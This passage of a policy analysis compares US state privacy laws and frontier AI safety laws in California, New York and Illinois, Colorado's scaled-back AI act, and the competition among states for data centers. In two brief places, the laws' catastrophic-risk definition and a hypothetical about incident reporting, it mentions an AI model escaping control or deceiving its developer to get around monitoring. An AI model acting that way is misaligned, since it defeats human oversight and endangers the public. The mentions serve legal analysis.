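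Some people thought California's privacy act might become a national floor. Other states began passing privacy laws, but most didn't copy California's. Companies preferred Virginia's text, which was short and familiar to them. California seems to have mainly influenced when other states acted. No state had a comprehensive privacy law before 2018, and 19 did by the end of 2024. The risk that other states would copy California probably also gave companies a reason to offer legislators a milder alternative.

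A strict law can also affect people in other states if companies follow it everywhere, even when no other legislature copies it. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) tested this with Europe's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week for about two years. Google and Facebook rewrote theirs for users worldwide. Of the 357 American and other non-European sites in the sample, only 18 percent changed their policies as much as those two did, and 37 percent added no new text between April and July 2018.

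The most direct comparison covers 67 services that had separate privacy policies for Americans and Europeans. If treating the two groups differently were too expensive, both policies should have changed in the same way. But at 33 of them, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the European policy. Frankenreiter concludes that most services gave Europeans more protection than Americans.

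This evidence is limited because a privacy policy may not match what a company does with data, and a website can probably tell a German from an American more easily than a Californian from a Nevadan. But the evidence still weakens the assumption that digital companies will follow the strictest rule everywhere because separate versions cost too much. Some companies extend a rule for other reasons, such as their reputation. ChoicePoint, for example, sent breach notices only to Californians at first and extended them to other states after people complained. A breach notice is also a rare expense, while a limit on collecting data can reduce a company's advertising revenue every day, so the company has more reason to confine the limit to one state.

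### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois has changed companies' conduct nationally by making violations expensive. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving further harm.

Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois suit over software that recognized faces in users' photos. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the settlement, the company announced that it would shut the system down worldwide and delete more than a billion people's face data. It cited public concern and unclear rules, so the suit was probably only part of the reason. The act more clearly affected Clearview AI, which sells a face-search tool built on photos from the internet. In a 2022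 settlement of a suit under the act, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the country.

Few states have copied Illinois's right to sue. Texas and Washington passed biometric laws that only the attorney general can enforce. Public enforcement can be expensive for companies too. Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024. But Texas passed its law in 2009 and did not sue under it until 2022, after private plaintiffs in Illinois had shown that such a case could succeed.

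Illinois also applied its act to employers, many of which used fingerprint scanners to record working hours. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's supreme court held that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the state limited each person to one recovery per company for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. Under that rule, White Castle's workers could claim between $9.5 million and $47.5 million.

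The change helps employers much more than large consumer platforms. A service that scanned the faces of five million Illinois residents without consent could still owe at least $5 billion. Employers can also avoid the act more easily than platforms can, by hiring in Indiana instead, so legislators had more reason to worry about losing jobs. But the court had suggested that legislators reconsider the damages rule, and they may have thought $17 billion was too much for a restaurant chain to pay over fingerprint scans.

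## What states have done with AI law

Three states have passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models, and the texts are similar enough to compare almost clause by clause. California was first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text with one much closer to California's. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026.

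California's law has applied since January 2026. The other two start in January 2027, and Illinois is delaying its most demanding requirements until 2028.

### Three frontier laws compared

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their shared definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

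| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
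| Registration and fees | None | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |

New York is stricter than California on most of these points. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, while California allows 15 days from discovery. But the New York act doesn't protect whistleblowers. Illinois combines New York's deadline and penalties with employee protections largely copied from California's, and also requires an audit.

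The auditor must check whether a developer has complied with the act and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report. Because the audit tests compliance, a developer with a weak safety framework could pass by faithfully following that framework.

The three laws also share some gaps. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy could copy a frontier model without triggering a report on that ground. The penalties are small, and $3 million is only 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold.

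The laws have become somewhat stricter from one state to the next, which is not what a race to the bottom would produce. But they look weaker than the bills that preceded them. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law omits this prohibition, and its maximum penalties are a tenth as large. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes other changes, such as the choice of regulator, to the aim of aligning the act with California's. California's law thus served as a model for New York's, but it also gave New York a reason to accept weaker rules.

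Audits had a similar history until Illinois acted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that California's legislators added an outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and that New York dropped one after fierce opposition. Illinois may have felt freer to keep its audit because developers had already accepted the rest of the template. The risks were also easier to see by then. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and even the White House briefly considered government reviews before release.

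### Whether a developer could leave

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to others, so a company that trains its model in Texas and sells access to New Yorkers has to comply. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same wording in its registration requirement.

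California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't specify where the developer or the model must be. California courts generally presume that state statutes govern only conduct within the state, but offering a model to Californians counts as such conduct. The bill's requirements are therefore mainly conditions on access to the California market, and a developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin would probably still have to publish a safety framework if it kept offering its models to Californians.

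A developer could still avoid some rules by moving. New York's test applies to each model separately, so the law would not cover a model that a company built elsewhere, used only internally and kept out of New York. That weakens the act's requirement that large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Whistleblower protections also depend partly on where people work. If a developer moved its safety team to Nevada, it could argue that California's labor code no longer protected those employees.

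Companies can't easily comply with the main requirements in only one state, because they publish their safety frameworks online and sell the same models everywhere. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine therefore calls the state laws a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and another firm, Crowell & Moring, describes them as essentially a national framework in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

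These laws are only a mild test of whether strict state rules spread through markets, because they require little that was new. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. Illinois's audit requirement will be a better test, since no state has required an audit before.

### The threat to leave California

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, adopt safety protocols before training began, and undergo annual outside audits. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

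OpenAI wrote to state senator Scott Wiener that his bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, so leaving would not exempt a company. He was right about the bill's legal reach, though a company could still have left in protest.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His veto message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report that recommended more transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53.

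Newsom's veto is some evidence that fear of losing firms can weaken even a market-access rule. It is hard to say how much that fear mattered, since he might have vetoed the bill for his stated reasons alone. SB 53, the later law, also targets the largest models, which suggests that his objection to the vetoed bill's burden mattered at least as much as his objection to its focus on size.

### Colorado's retreat

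Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad state AI law, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and users to prevent algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about things like jobs, schooling and health care. This duty covered unlawful differences in outcomes even when nobody intended them, so a hospital could have violated the act if its software gave Black patients less access to a treatment. Businesses using the systems would also have had to run risk-management programs and assess each system's impact every year.

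Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI act on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the act was due to start. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, and mainly provides for notice, documentation and certain consumer rights. It eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It also drops the risk-management programs and annual impact assessments, which Marmor, Serafino and Sisto rank among the old act's most burdensome requirements (*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026).

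Four explanations are plausible: the cost of compliance, industry pressure, fear of losing firms, and federal litigation.

Colorado officials were reconsidering the state's AI act before the lawsuit against it. Governor Polis objected to the act when he signed it in May 2024. He thought its compliance rules were too complex, disliked penalizing results regardless of intent, and worried that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. He asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025, months before the executive order, they postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement three days later. CBS News' *Colorado governor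 signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes the replacement as years in the making.

The changes also match the complaints about cost better than they match the lawsuit. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) summarizes the department's two claims, both under the Equal Protection Clause:

- The act pushed companies to discriminate, because the only way to correct an unintended statistical disparity in something like hiring was to take race or sex into account.
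- The act allowed some deliberate discrimination by exempting systems that companies used to increase diversity.

Removing the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination largely addresses both claims. But legislators also removed the impact assessments, which were not the focus of the department's case, and kept some disclosure requirements, even though xAI had argued that the act's disclosures were compelled speech. The suit may have made it harder for supporters of the old act to insist on another delay, but it probably did not determine what replaced the act.

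Compliance costs are hard to separate from industry pressure, because much of the industry's complaint was about cost. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the new law to broader concern about overregulation, citing the federal campaign against state AI laws and a European agreement to delay the EU's AI Act. That agreement came in the same month as Colorado's new law, so it cannot have influenced the drafting much.

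Fear of losing firms has the least direct evidence. xAI complained that the act applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was. If so, xAI could not have escaped the act by avoiding Colorado offices. The act also covered businesses that use AI, and some of those could hire elsewhere, much as Illinois employers could avoid the state's biometric privacy law. Polis worried about the effect on the technology industry, but he and the business critics mostly objected to the burden, which they could have done even if no other state were competing for firms.

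The retreat had little effect on the federal campaign. In July the Federal Trade Commission was still using the 2024 act as its main example of a harmful state law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The Justice Department's argument would be hard to apply to the frontier laws, which do not require developers to equalize outcomes between groups.

### Texas and the shift to narrower laws

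The law Texas enacted was milder from the start. The Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 began as a bill resembling Colorado's, but legislators cut it back heavily. The final act prohibits, among other things, developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A difference in outcomes is not enough to prove intent, so the hospital in the Colorado example would probably not have broken Texas law. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation.

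The act covers companies that do business in Texas or whose products Texans use, so Texas could not have attracted a developer by exempting it from rules that would otherwise apply to it nationwide. The state's Republican legislators may have wanted to advertise a friendly business climate, but their opposition to liability for unintended discrimination was reason enough to pass a law like this.

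Other states have also moved toward narrower bills. The Associated Press found, in the report carried by ABC News, that this shift included a retreat from holding developers responsible for biased systems. The frontier laws fit this pattern, since they cover only a few companies and a few extreme risks.

Counts of pending bills overstate how much states regulate AI. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, told Congress in 2025 that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He was arguing for federal preemption. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that states adopted that year, about a tenth of Thierer's figure. Some of those concerned state agencies' own use of AI and placed no duties on companies.

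CCIA, a technology trade group, said in an announcement that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 introduced AI bills. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, groups the bills by subject: safety rules, chatbots and children's online safety, watermarks for AI-generated content, and digital replicas of real people. He gives no totals, but names California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active states on safety rules. The Associated Press reported an increase in bills over 2025, based on a second tracker from the Future of Privacy Forum, whose members include companies. The number of bills doesn't measure whether the rules are getting stricter.

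### Competition for data centers

States compete openly for data centers, which bring construction work and property tax revenue to the places where they are built. More than 30 states offer tax breaks for them, usually by exempting their equipment from sales tax. In a state with a 6 percent sales tax, a company that installs $10 billion worth of servers would save $600 million.

That is far more than a developer could save by avoiding a frontier law. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company selling to Californians has to comply wherever its servers are. Weakening such a law would therefore be a poor way to attract a data center. States can also court data centers while regulating frontier AI. Illinois has exempted qualifying data centers from sales tax since 2019, and it passed the strictest frontier law in the country.

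The best evidence that competition for investment has affected AI rules comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In March 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill on high-risk AI that resembled Colorado's act, warning that it would harm job creation and business investment. The bill would have regulated how companies build and use AI for important decisions, largely regardless of where their data centers were. Like Vermont's governor on privacy law, Youngkin was concerned that a strict rule would hurt the state's reputation with businesses. He may also simply have opposed the regulation.

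Local voters are less eager for the investment than state governments are. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. The votes were about local effects, so they are weak evidence of whether voters support AI safety laws, but they suggest that voters don't think the jobs and tax revenue make up for these problems.

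### A costly patchwork or a useful experiment

Critics of state AI laws argue that companies face a growing number of inconsistent rules. CCIA warns that differing definitions, obligations and enforcement standards raise costs and make it harder to develop new products. Thierer says some states have far more influence on national markets than others, and that California and New York should not set AI policy for the whole country. His argument is similar to Revesz's case for a federal ceiling on product rules.

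The frontier laws give this argument some support. Suppose a developer finds that a model has been deceiving it to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. The developer must report this within 72 hours to a new office in New York's financial regulator and to two Illinois authorities, and within 15 days to California's emergency services office. It must also register in New York and Illinois, which have different renewal periods, and pay a share of both states' administrative costs.

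But these differences seem manageable. The developer can write one report to meet the shortest deadline and send it to all the agencies. The companies with the most duties each earn more than $500 million a year, and the laws don't apply to a start-up that builds on someone else's model. Each law lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own, though Illinois requires that standard to include outside audits. The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on chatbots, hiring tools and digital replicas, which affect many smaller companies and have no common template.

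Nobody appears to have measured what the frontier laws cost. CCIA's announcement includes no figure, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet. An annual audit will probably be the largest new expense. If it cost $5 million, which is only a guess, it would be 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company required to have one and much less for the leading developers.

Courts are unlikely to do much about the patchwork of state AI laws. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and judges infer from this that states may not burden that commerce excessively. xAI relied on this limit in Colorado, arguing that it might have to retrain its models nationwide to satisfy one state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, though most of the farms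 were elsewhere. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies operate in other states. xAI could still win by showing that a law's burdens clearly exceed its local benefits, but that is hard to show.

CSIS sees the states as test beds. It compares six state bills with European and voluntary frameworks and finds agreement on four basics: developers should adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. CSIS thinks Congress could build on the result. This approach also appeals across party lines. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a frontier AI bill from a Republican legislator in Michigan, and the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

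The states' experience so far shows which AI bills can pass, but not yet which rules work. Colorado abandoned its 2024 act before anyone could observe its costs or whether it reduced discrimination, and California's SB 1047 never became law. The laws that did pass are so similar that comparing states may reveal little, except about the effect of outside audits. California's first public summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, and Illinois's first audits begin a year later.
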